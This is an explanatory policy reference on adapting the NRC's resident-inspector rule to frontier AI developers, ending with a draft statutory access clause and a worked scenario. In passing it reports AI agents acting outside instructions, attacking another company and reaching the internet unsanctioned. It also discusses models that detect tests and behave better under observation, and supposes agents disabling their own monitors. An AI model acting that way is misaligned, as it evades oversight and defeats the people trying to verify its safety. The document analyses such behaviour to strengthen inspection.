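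California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It does not give officials a right of entry or continuing access. Neither does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, though it assigns oversight to the Department of Financial Services, an agency that examines banks.

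Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over material on request, potentially including a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Officials would get deep access to the model but no right to enter the company's premises or stay there.

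The White House has relied on a voluntary commitment. According to Anthropic, companies that signed its Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge concerns private organizations and gives government officials no right of entry. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

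Private evaluators therefore have the deepest access to AI developers today, though the companies can turn them away. Officials have legal powers, but these mostly don't include a right to enter the companies' premises.

### Does an inspector need a permanent desk?

Michael Bennett, building on a 2025 paper by Peter Wills, argues that governments should supervise frontier AI developers continuously, but that officials would not usually need a permanent desk at the company. Under Bennett's proposal, officials could demand almost any relevant document, attend meetings and question staff. They would receive information continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and each team would concentrate on one company for long enough to understand it. Wills would also let supervisors delay, change or reverse the release of a model.

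Bennett takes banking as his main example. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They spent most of their time reviewing the banks' reports, some of which arrived daily. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, tends to keep examiners at the banks, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett infers that where examiners sit is a practical matter, and that AI is closer to banking than to nuclear power because so much of the work happens on computers.

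He makes an exception for close study of a model's internal workings, which he thinks supervisors should do at the company's offices to protect its secrets. This exception may be larger than it looks, because if developers allow the most sensitive access only on their own premises, as OpenAI does with its assessors, a supervisor who needs that access every week will need office space there.

Bennett's case for continuous supervision is stronger than his case against residence. He argues that continuous supervision suits industries that are complex, change fast and have strong reasons to game fixed rules, if an accident would be very damaging and there are few companies to watch. AI fits that description well. But the British example shows only that regulators can supervise banks from outside the banks' offices, not how much they miss by doing so.

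### The NRC's four benefits at an AI developer

In 1977 the NRC's staff expected resident inspectors to improve its knowledge of each plant, reduce its dependence on company records, increase its confidence in management controls and speed up its response to incidents. All four benefits could apply at an AI developer, but some depend much more than others on the inspector having a desk there.

A reactor inspector has to be at the plant to notice a leaking pump or a tired operator. At an AI developer, an inspector with the right account could see most of the equivalent current conditions from another city, such as the progress of a training run or the actions of an AI agent. Sitting beside the engineers would not help much in watching the agents, which can work all night and produce far more text than anyone could read. The inspector would need software to search the logs and continuing permission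 to use it.

Being on site would still help an inspector know what to look for. At a planning meeting, for example, the inspector could learn that a team intended to start a large training run on Friday or give its agents access to a new system. A remote inspector could join by video, but only if they knew about the meeting.

An AI inspector could depend less on records than a reactor inspector does, with or without a desk at the company. A resident inspector at a reactor cannot go back and watch an old pump test, but an AI inspector who reads that a model passed a safety test can run the test again if the company has kept that version of the model and provides access to it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has cautioned that repeating a test may require the model's weights. The result can also depend on the "harness", the software that connects a model to its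 tools, so the inspector would need that too.

Repeating a test is less useful if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual. The no-warning rule addresses a similar problem with nuclear plant staff, but no rule can stop a model from detecting a test. An inspector would also want records of what models did in ordinary internal use. Computers generate many of these automatically, so they are harder to alter than a technician's form, but the company still decides what to log and how long to keep it. An inspector who could search the original logs would depend less on the company than one who received a selection.

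Resident inspectors would probably add most to outsiders' confidence in management controls. Whether a company is safe depends partly on what managers do when a monitor raises an alarm two days before a release, and outsiders cannot learn that from a written policy. Someone who works in the building may hear that a team has stopped reading its alerts, or notice that the people who object to a launch are no longer at the meeting. An AI inspector could also work in the head office, where executives make the big decisions, while a resident at a nuclear plant is often far from it.

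Outsiders have already found weaknesses of this kind without a permanent post. For example, METR's 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps. A temporary team can test a control thoroughly, but it cannot tell whether the company still operates the control six months after the team leaves.

Resident inspectors could speed up the response to incidents. According to Сизов, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two from late August 2026. In one earlier case, out-of-control OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. METR helped investigate and, according to IT之家, examined thousands of logs on company laptops. An inspector who already had an account and knew the systems could have started sooner and made sure nobody deleted anything.

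An inspector's location would matter less at an AI developer than at a reactor. A reactor's resident inspector can walk to the control room and confirm the readings, but an AI incident may be happening in a data center hundreds of miles away. A desk at headquarters would be most useful if the company cut off remote connections to contain the problem. A resident could not report an incident that neither the company nor the resident had noticed. Сизов links to news reports, some of which describe OpenAI agents reaching the internet without the company's knowledge.

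Continuing access to a developer's systems would therefore provide most of the benefits the NRC claimed for residents. Inspectors with a permanent place in the building would also learn informally how the company makes decisions, and might see material that the company will not let off the premises.

### Nobody agrees on how to measure safety

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can compare a reading with a legal limit, but AI has few such limits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" developers is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests, so an inspector could confirm that a score was accurate without learning whether the model was safe.

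Bennett replies that this uncertainty favors supervision over fixed rules, because supervisors can change what they examine as knowledge improves. An inspector could also do useful work without a general measure of safety, by checking whether the company ran the tests it described, followed its own policies and told the public the truth about incidents.

Neither reply fully answers Cotra. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can challenge it and develop better standards. If the public had to accept an inspector's confidential judgment instead, it would be in much the same position as readers of METR's redacted report. Companies could even cite the residents as a reason to publish less.

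### Capture

The worry about residents' objectivity applies to AI evaluators too. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Goodfire's ties are more commercial. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contract work.

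These are mainly arguments against relying on private evaluators. Government residents would avoid some of the problems because the company could not choose them or send them away, and federal conflict-of-interest rules would cover them. Wills suggests further protections drawn from banking, including rotation at least every five years, a gap of several years before a supervisor can work for a supervised company, and reviews that compare the same issue across several companies. He also suggests moving some on-site work elsewhere, which would lose some of the benefits of an on-site office.

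The risk of resident inspectors losing their objectivity would still be greater at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. Many people who study AI risk know one another, and an AI developer can offer an inspector far more money than the government pays. A long ban on joining the industry would reduce the temptation but also discourage people from becoming inspectors. The NRC's experience offers little reassurance, because the agency never found a good way to measure whether its residents had lost their objectivity.

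### Theft of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Each outsider with access is another person whom a thief could bribe, threaten or hack. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, METR noticed attackers probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

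The risk of theft is a much stronger objection to sending weights or secret documents to an evaluator or a government agency than to admitting an inspector who works in the company's building, on its equipment and under the same controls as its staff. A few inspectors would add little to the risk from the developer's own employees, and most would not need to copy the weights. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to prefer resident inspectors to remote access, at least for the most sensitive material.

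But the company controls the equipment, so it can record every file the inspector opens and work out what the inspector is investigating. Some logging is necessary for security, but it would give managers the kind of warning that the NRC's rules try to prevent, unless the company kept the logs from the teams under inspection.

### Too few experts

An inspector who doesn't understand how developers train a model could be in the right room and still miss the problem, as the residents at Davis-Besse failed to recognize what the acid on the reactor lid meant. People with the necessary skills are scarce, and many already work for the companies. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and METR's team of six there is less than half the size of the teams the Federal Reserve assigned to large banks.

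But few inspectors would be needed. Bennett estimates that between three and six US companies work at the frontier. If each had a team the size of the Federal Reserve's, the government would need between 45 and 120 people, fewer than the NRC's roughly 150 residents. Inspectors who were not leading researchers could check security, trace how the company handled a warning or interview staff, and call in specialists for anything they did not understand.

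The government would find it hard to hire even 45 people at ordinary civil service pay, and it would compete with private evaluators for many of the same candidates. It could appoint some of those evaluators to work on its behalf, as the EU's AI Act allows. That would give them legal authority the company could not withdraw, but it would not increase the number of people who know how to do the work. An AI inspectorate that grew as quickly as the NRC's resident program did after Three Mile Island might take its staff from the organizations that now provide the only close outside scrutiny.

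## What would an equivalent clause for AI developers need to say?

The NRC can send an inspector into a reactor because the company running it needs a federal license and accepts inspection as one of the terms. No company needs a federal license to train an AI model in the United States. 10 CFR 50.70 would therefore give an official no right to enter an AI developer's office, and Congress would first have to create a legal basis for inspection.

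### The missing license

The government has restrained AI developers by other means. Thomas recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Such pressure can delay a product, but it gives officials no right to enter an office or open an account. METR and other private assessors have access to the companies under contracts that cover only those assessors.

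A developer could also argue that AI is not a closely regulated industry, so inspectors need a warrant. The Supreme Court has accepted that a new industry can qualify, but it looks at how thoroughly the law regulates the business. Federal law barely regulates AI development. Congress could change that by enacting detailed safety duties, but probably not by simply declaring the industry closely regulated.

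Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would supply part of the basis for an equivalent clause. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest. This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on private "independent verification organizations" for testing.

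The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which one of its sponsors has since revised, contains an access clause that is useful to a drafter. It would require the largest developers to give their verification organization "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information it reasonably needs. The clause does not mention premises, unannounced visits or a place to work, and it gives access to a private body that the developer hires.

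### What Congress would have to supply

The statute would first have to define which companies it covers. Many proposals use the computing power that went into training a model, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing coverage on the company instead, and their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They point out that a computing threshold raises questions such as whether failed training runs count. It can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding in 2024 but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

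A spending test suits inspection particularly well because resident inspectors would watch how an organization behaves, including how it vets its staff and guards its secrets. Those duties should not start and stop with each model.

The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. Its access clause applies only to a developer of a model above 10^26 operations that, over 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and kept it for internal use might have too little revenue to be covered, although internal use is one of the main reasons for wanting inspectors. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

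Congress would then have to attach inspection to a license or registration. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers could not build or run a frontier model unless they filed a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts and paid a fee. The Act's registration section does not make inspection a condition, but a drafter could add that in a sentence. In *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court listed registrations alongside permits and licenses as benefits that the government may generally make conditional on reasonable safety inspections.

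The developers' best reply is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had argued that it could require raisin growers to hand over part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. The Court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit, and distinguished an earlier case on pesticide registration because raisins are "a healthy snack", not dangerous pesticides. Developers would argue that writing and running software is just as ordinary as selling raisins. The government would compare frontier models to pesticides, and could cite the incidents in which models have hacked other companies' systems. Its argument is strongest for the few developers with the most dangerous models, which is a reason to define the class of covered developers narrowly.

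The statute should also limit what inspectors may look for, because a court is more likely to accept warrantless entry if Congress sets the limits itself. Section 161(o) extends to antitrust, but an AI clause should cover only safety, security and incident reporting. It should keep inspectors out of customers' conversations unless an incident involves them. Requiring resident inspectors at every covered company would settle how often inspections happen and stop officials from singling out a company they dislike.

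If a court rejected warrantless entry, the agency would fall back on a warrant procedure. An ordinary warrant names a place, but a model may run on rented machines in several states at once. The statute should therefore let one federal judge authorize access to any system the developer controls, without notifying the developer first. It should also let the agency support its warrant application with a published inspection plan instead of evidence of a violation.

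### Why the details belong in the statute

The NRC's office rule depends on both Section 161(o), which does not mention offices, and a general power to make rules. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's reading, especially one it adopted early and has kept, but they need not follow it.

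*Loper Bright* involved an arrangement similar to resident inspection. A fisheries law let the government require fishing boats to carry observers to collect data. The agency made Atlantic herring boats pay for some observers, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The law expressly required three other groups of vessels to pay but did not address payment by herring boats. The Court did not decide whether the agency's payment rule was valid, and sent the dispute back for lower courts to interpret the law without deferring to the agency.

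An AI statute that authorized inspections but omitted offices, accounts and computing time would invite the same lawsuit. The NRC can at least cite an office-space rule that has been in force since 1979. A new agency would have no such record, and it would be asking for computing time, which costs far more than office space.

Congress can still expressly direct an agency to define a term or fill in details, and a court will then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Congress should therefore grant the main rights itself: entry, workspace, system access, computing time and inspection without advance warning. It could expressly leave fast-changing matters to the agency, such as which internal tools an inspector's account must reach.

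### From the reactor rule to an AI rule

The table takes the wording of the NRC rule in order.

| 10 CFR 50.70 | What it achieves at a reactor | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Inspection of "records, premises, activities" and licensed materials | Inspectors can watch work as well as read about it | Add code, training runs, models and the systems that run them |
| (a) "related to the license" | Keeps inspectors out of the company's other business | Limit inspection to the statute's safety, security and reporting duties |
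| (b)(1) Rent-free office for inspectors' "exclusive use" | Residents can work close to the plant | A room and a private workspace on the developer's systems |
| (b)(1) "visual and acoustic privacy" | Managers cannot watch or overhear inspectors | Managers cannot read inspectors' searches, notes or results |
| (b)(1) Heat, light, power and cleaning | Makes the room usable | Computing time and help from engineers |
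| (b)(2) "Adequate" space, with 250 square feet as a guide | Ties the burden to the need | Tie computing time to the tests that inspectors need to run |
| (b)(2) The NRC supplies furniture and equipment | Limits the company's costs | The agency supplies its own tests |
| (b)(3) "immediate unfettered access" | Prevents delay at the gate | Accounts that already work when an inspector needs them |
| (b)(3) "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" | Gives both sides a simple benchmark | Name the group of employees whose access inspectors match |
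| (b)(3) Identification and access controls | Inspectors follow the plant's safety and security rules | Inspectors follow the security rules for that group |
| (b)(4) Nobody announces an inspector | Inspectors see ordinary work | Cover automatic notices and AI models as well as people |

### Where is the facility?

Nearly everything an inspector needs at a reactor is on one site. An AI developer's engineers may work in San Francisco while its models train in another company's data center in Texas. A right of access to "the facility" would lead to disputes about which building Congress meant, so the clause should cover whatever the developer uses to train, test, run or guard its models, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

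The code covered by the clause should include training code and the software that monitors models and connects them to tools. Inspectors need to read this code but not change it.

A developer saves many versions of a model during training and may delete most of them, and an inspector can't test a version that no longer exists. The FRONTIER Act would make developers keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but that provision does not expressly cover the models themselves. An AI clause should require developers to keep every version they use internally, along with its logs and test settings.

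The clause also needs to mention internal use explicitly. In the FRONTIER Act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the bill needs a separate sentence to include internal use in its assessments. Without that sentence, assessors might see only what customers see. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses its own model to trade on financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the other systems and people involved, so inspectors would need to see those as well as the model.

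Cloud providers and contractors hold no developer's license, so a clause that binds only licensees would not reach them. The reactor rule has the same weakness, and at Callaway the NRC overcame it only by threatening the utility's construction permits. An AI clause could require developers to use only suppliers that have agreed in writing to give inspectors access. Inspectors would seldom need to enter a rented data center, since the developer's cloud account shows most of what happens there. The provider's billing records would be more useful, because they could reveal computing that the developer had not disclosed.

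### Which employee?

Defining an inspector's access by that of regular employees works tolerably well at a reactor. At an AI developer, regular employees' access varies widely. A recruiter cannot open the training code, and a researcher may know nothing about a secret project in the same office. A company could give an inspector the recruiter's access and claim to have complied.

The clause should therefore name the tier, and the best choice is the staff who assess, monitor or secure the particular model, because their work is closest to the inspector's. Anthropic already uses its risk assessment teams as the standard for METR's access. But if inspectors' rights depend on what those teams can see, a company can restrict inspectors' access by restricting its own safety staff's access. It could also start a project without assigning any safety staff. The clause needs a fallback for that case,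 such as giving inspectors the same access as the people who use the model.

Inspectors should be able to read whatever members of the tier can read, but not edit code or start training runs. An inspector who could do either might cause an accident, and the company could then blame the inspector.

### A private workspace

A locked office would keep an inspector's conversations private, but an inspector at an AI developer would do most of their work on the company's systems, which record every search. A manager who saw that the inspector had opened 40 files about one failed test could guess the subject of the next interview.

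The company can't stop keeping records, because it must be able to notice a thief using an inspector's account. It could let automatic alarms run as usual but seal the detailed logs. A small security team could open them to investigate a suspected breach, but it would have to notify the agency and could not tell the teams under inspection. The agency could keep a duplicate log to check who had opened the sealed logs.

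An engineer might still notice an unexplained load on a busy cluster and guess that inspectors were running a test. If inspectors had a standing allocation of computing time and used it every day, any one test would be less conspicuous.

### Computing time in place of heat and light

An AI clause needs to require the developer to provide computing time, because a right to test a model is no use without machines to run it on, just as a room without electricity is no use to a resident inspector. It also needs to require some hours from engineers who can explain an undocumented tool or get an old version working again.

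Computing for inspectors could cost far more than an office. The NRC could defend requiring free office space partly because the burden was small, but a developer short of chips could fairly object to an unlimited claim on them. A reasonable limit would be the amount of computing the developer used for its own safety tests on the same model. The government would pay for anything beyond that. A company that tested very little would then owe inspectors very little, so the agency should be able to set a minimum.

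Engineers who help an inspector will learn what the inspector is looking at. The clause should let inspectors choose which engineers to ask for help, and forbid those engineers from telling others what the inspector is looking at.

### Warnings to staff

The reactor rule was written for sites where people might announce an inspector at the gate or over a loudspeaker. At an AI company, much of this happens automatically through software. A shared document may show who is reading it, a chat channel may post a notice when someone joins, and a calendar may reveal a meeting. A ban on telling colleagues would not cover any of these, so the clause should also require the developer to switch off automatic notices that would reveal an inspector's activity.

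The nuclear industry complained in 1988 that no company could "ensure" that all its staff kept quiet about an inspector's presence. The complaint would be stronger at an AI company, where resident inspectors would sit among the people they inspect. Drafters could make the developer strictly responsible for warnings sent by its software but punish remarks only when someone meant to give a warning. The clause should also include an exception for emergencies, which the reactor rule lacks.

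### Models that notice a test

The reactor rule prohibits warning "other persons at the facility" that an inspector has arrived. An AI model is not a person, but it may change its behavior when it detects an inspection. Agents that read the company's chat and calendars could learn that an inspector is there.

During safety tests, researchers have often seen models write that the task looks like a test. An inspector who saw good behavior and innocent reasoning could not be sure that either would continue in ordinary use.

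The clause could forbid the developer to give a model clues that it is being tested, though no statute can guarantee that the model won't recognize a test. Inspectors' sessions should use the same model version, instructions, tools and safeguards as ordinary internal work, and should carry no label that the model can read. The developer should not train the model on those sessions or on the agency's unpublished tests, because the model could learn to recognize them.

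A test that gives a model the chance to steal a password may still look contrived, however the session is labeled. The clause should therefore also let inspectors read records of real work the model did before they requested access, when it had no inspection to detect. If the model misbehaved more often in that work than in the tests, the inspectors would know not to rely on the tests. But these records may contain few of the tempting situations that inspectors care about.

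### Security, secrets and the inspectors themselves

The agency should vet inspectors and give them the security clearances that work on cyberattacks or biological weapons may require. A developer should be able to report a specific concern about an inspector but not veto the inspector. If the agency needed time to look into the concern, it could send a substitute so that the inspection wasn't delayed.

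Inspectors can do nearly all their work without taking a copy of a model's weights, so the clause should forbid them to take one but let them run the model on the developer's systems. The clause should not let the developer withhold information merely because it is a trade secret, since federal employees already face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authorization.

The clause would need a separate rule for publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would redact the public version of an assessment, and a Commerce Department official could review a redaction that looked too broad. The permitted grounds for redaction include protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Such redactions could keep useful information from attackers, but they could also hide a finding that a safeguard doesn't work. An inspection agency should make the redactions itself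 after hearing the developer's objections, as the NRC does.

Inspectors should have no power to direct a training run or approve a model, just as the NRC's residents have no power to run a reactor. An inspector who found an immediate danger would report it to the agency, and a senior official would decide whether to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would give that decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the use of a model for up to 45 days under a provisional order.

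The limits should bind the rest of the government too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center were asked to report informally to a White House office. Residents would know about unreleased products and private disputes at some of the country's most valuable companies, and a White House could use that knowledge to reward or punish those companies. Thomas argues that formal independence no longer protects an agency, because the president can now remove its leaders at will. A statute could at least restrict the use of inspection material to the Act's purposes and require a written record of every outside request for it.

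An AI statute should limit how long resident inspectors can stay at one company, a limit the NRC sets only in its manual. A five-year limit would give inspectors time to learn how one developer works. The statute should also ban them from working for any developer for two years afterward.

### Refusal and delay

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that denied its assessors access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. That is well above the NRC's maximum, but any company subject to the access clause would have spent an average of at least $9 million a day on AI over the previous three years. If such a company wanted to hide something until after a product launch, it might accept $7 million in penalties to delay access by a week.

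A maximum penalty tied to a developer's daily spending would grow with the company. The agency should also be able to order a developer to stop using a model until inspectors have seen it, which would remove the benefit of stalling. If inspectors request old records, the developer should be able to get a judge's ruling before any penalty begins, as long as it preserves the records. Access to live systems needs a stricter rule because the evidence may change within minutes.

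### An illustrative clause

The clause below is this reference's own draft and comes from no bill. "The Agency" means whichever body Congress chose.

1. This section applies to a company that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing general-purpose AI ("the developer"). The developer may continue that work only under a license from the Agency. Compliance with this section is a condition of the license.
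2. The Agency must station at least two inspectors at each developer. They may inspect only to check compliance with this Act's safety, security and incident-reporting duties.
3. The developer must let inspectors examine its premises, records, code, training runs, models and systems, and watch its activities, so far as these relate to those duties. This includes unreleased models, internal use, and anything the developer rents or obtains from a contractor. The developer may use only suppliers that have agreed in writing to this access.
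4. The developer must admit inspectors immediately whenever its employees have access, and keep their accounts working at all hours. The accounts must match the widest read access of any employee who assesses, monitors or secures the model concerned. If nobody does so, they must match that of the employees who use it. Inspectors must follow the same security controls as those employees.
5. The developer must provide a private room and a private digital workspace without charge. It may examine inspectors' searches, notes and results only to investigate a suspected security breach, and must notify the Agency when it does.
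6. The developer must provide the engineering help and computing time that inspectors need to test its models. The Agency must pay for computing time beyond the amount the developer used for its own safety tests on the same model, or beyond a minimum that the Agency sets by regulation, whichever is greater.
7. Except in an emergency or at an inspector's request, the developer must not reveal an inspector's presence or activity to its staff, contractors or AI models. This duty covers automatic notices.
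8. Unless an inspector asks otherwise, the developer must provide the same model, instructions, tools and safeguards that its employees use. It must not label inspectors' sessions as tests or train models on them.
9. Inspectors must not remove model weights from the developer's systems. The Agency decides what to publish after considering the developer's objections.
10. The Agency must vet inspectors and move them after five years at most. Inspectors must have no financial interest in any developer, and must not work for one within two years of leaving. They must not direct a developer's work or approve its models.
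11. The developer must keep each model version that it uses internally, with its logs and test settings, for one year after the last use. It must keep anything an inspector has requested until the Agency releases it.
12. If the developer refuses or delays access, a court may fine it up to its average daily AI spending for each day, and the Agency may suspend its use of the model concerned. A federal judge may issue a warrant without notice, on the basis of the Agency's published inspection plan, for any system the developer controls. The developer has two working days to ask a judge to review a demand for existing records. No fine accrues until the judge rules, provided that the developer preserves the records.

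### An unreleased model on rented machines

Suppose that at 9 p.m. on a Thursday, a resident inspector asks without warning to see an unreleased model. The company's agents have used the model for two weeks to write research code on machines owned by a cloud provider in another state.

The model is covered even though no customer has used it, because paragraph 3 includes internal use. Nobody has to calculate how much computing went into training it, since the test in paragraph 1 is based only on the company's spending.

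The inspector can log in at once if the developer has kept the account up to date. If the model belongs to a restricted project of 30 people, none in a safety role, the company might argue that no safety employee has access for the inspector to match. The fallback in paragraph 4 covers this case by giving the inspector the same view as the people who use the model.

The engineer on duty may help but may not post a message about the visit, especially not in a channel the agents read. The inspector first opens the logs from the past two weeks, because nobody wrote them with an inspection in mind. They show what the agents did, which tools they used and whether anyone responded to alarms.

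Testing the model is harder. If the inspector gives it the same tools as the working agents, a test could change real code or reach the internet, but without those connections the model may detect that something is missing. The clause can't remove this conflict between safety and realism. Paragraph 8 leaves the choice to the inspector, who would do best to watch the live agents and run risky tests only on an isolated copy.

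The cloud provider has already agreed to give access, so the inspector can compare its usage records with what the developer has shown. But paragraph 7 only stops the developer from warning others, so the provider could still tell the developer that an inspector has asked for the records. The written agreement in paragraph 3 should require the provider to keep such requests secret from the developer.

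A company lawyer might object that the model contains trade secrets, but the clause has no exception for them. If the lawyer still refused access, the inspector could not force it. The agency could suspend the model's use and ask a judge for a warrant that night, while paragraph 11 would forbid the company to delete the logs. If the logs showed that the agents had been disabling their own monitors, the inspector would have to call the agency, because a resident inspector has no authority to shut the agents down.

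### Where drafters could differ

The biggest choice is between government inspectors and private ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. Thomas prefers an industry-funded body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, with a mostly independent board. It could pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress does not let civil servants earn, and the president could not dismiss its board. Both arguments are sound, and the choice depends on whether a drafter worries more about pressure from the industry or from the White House, though most of the clause would work with either kind of inspector.

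Drafters could also require licenses for models instead of companies. Under the MONITOR Act's approach, private organizations would test each advanced model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement depends on the evaluator's capacity. If the evaluator is slow, the law must either delay every release or let developers release models without an answer. Resident inspectors with a continuing right of access would not face that deadline, but they would not stop a bad release by themselves, so Congress could adopt both approaches.

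The threshold is debatable too. Thomas would start with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, partly so that startups have a say in writing the rules. A $1 billion spending test would spare most startups but could miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. A power to add individual companies would fix that, but it would give officials back some of the discretion that worries courts.

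The room is optional. A drafter who thinks accounts and meetings provide most of the benefit could delete it from paragraph 5, which would avoid the hardest constitutional question about the NRC's rule.

When the clause takes effect may matter as much as what it says. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. An agency needs less time to send in two inspectors with accounts than to write safety standards and hire staff, so Congress could bring the access clause into force first. The inspectors could then learn how the companies work while the agency writes the standards.
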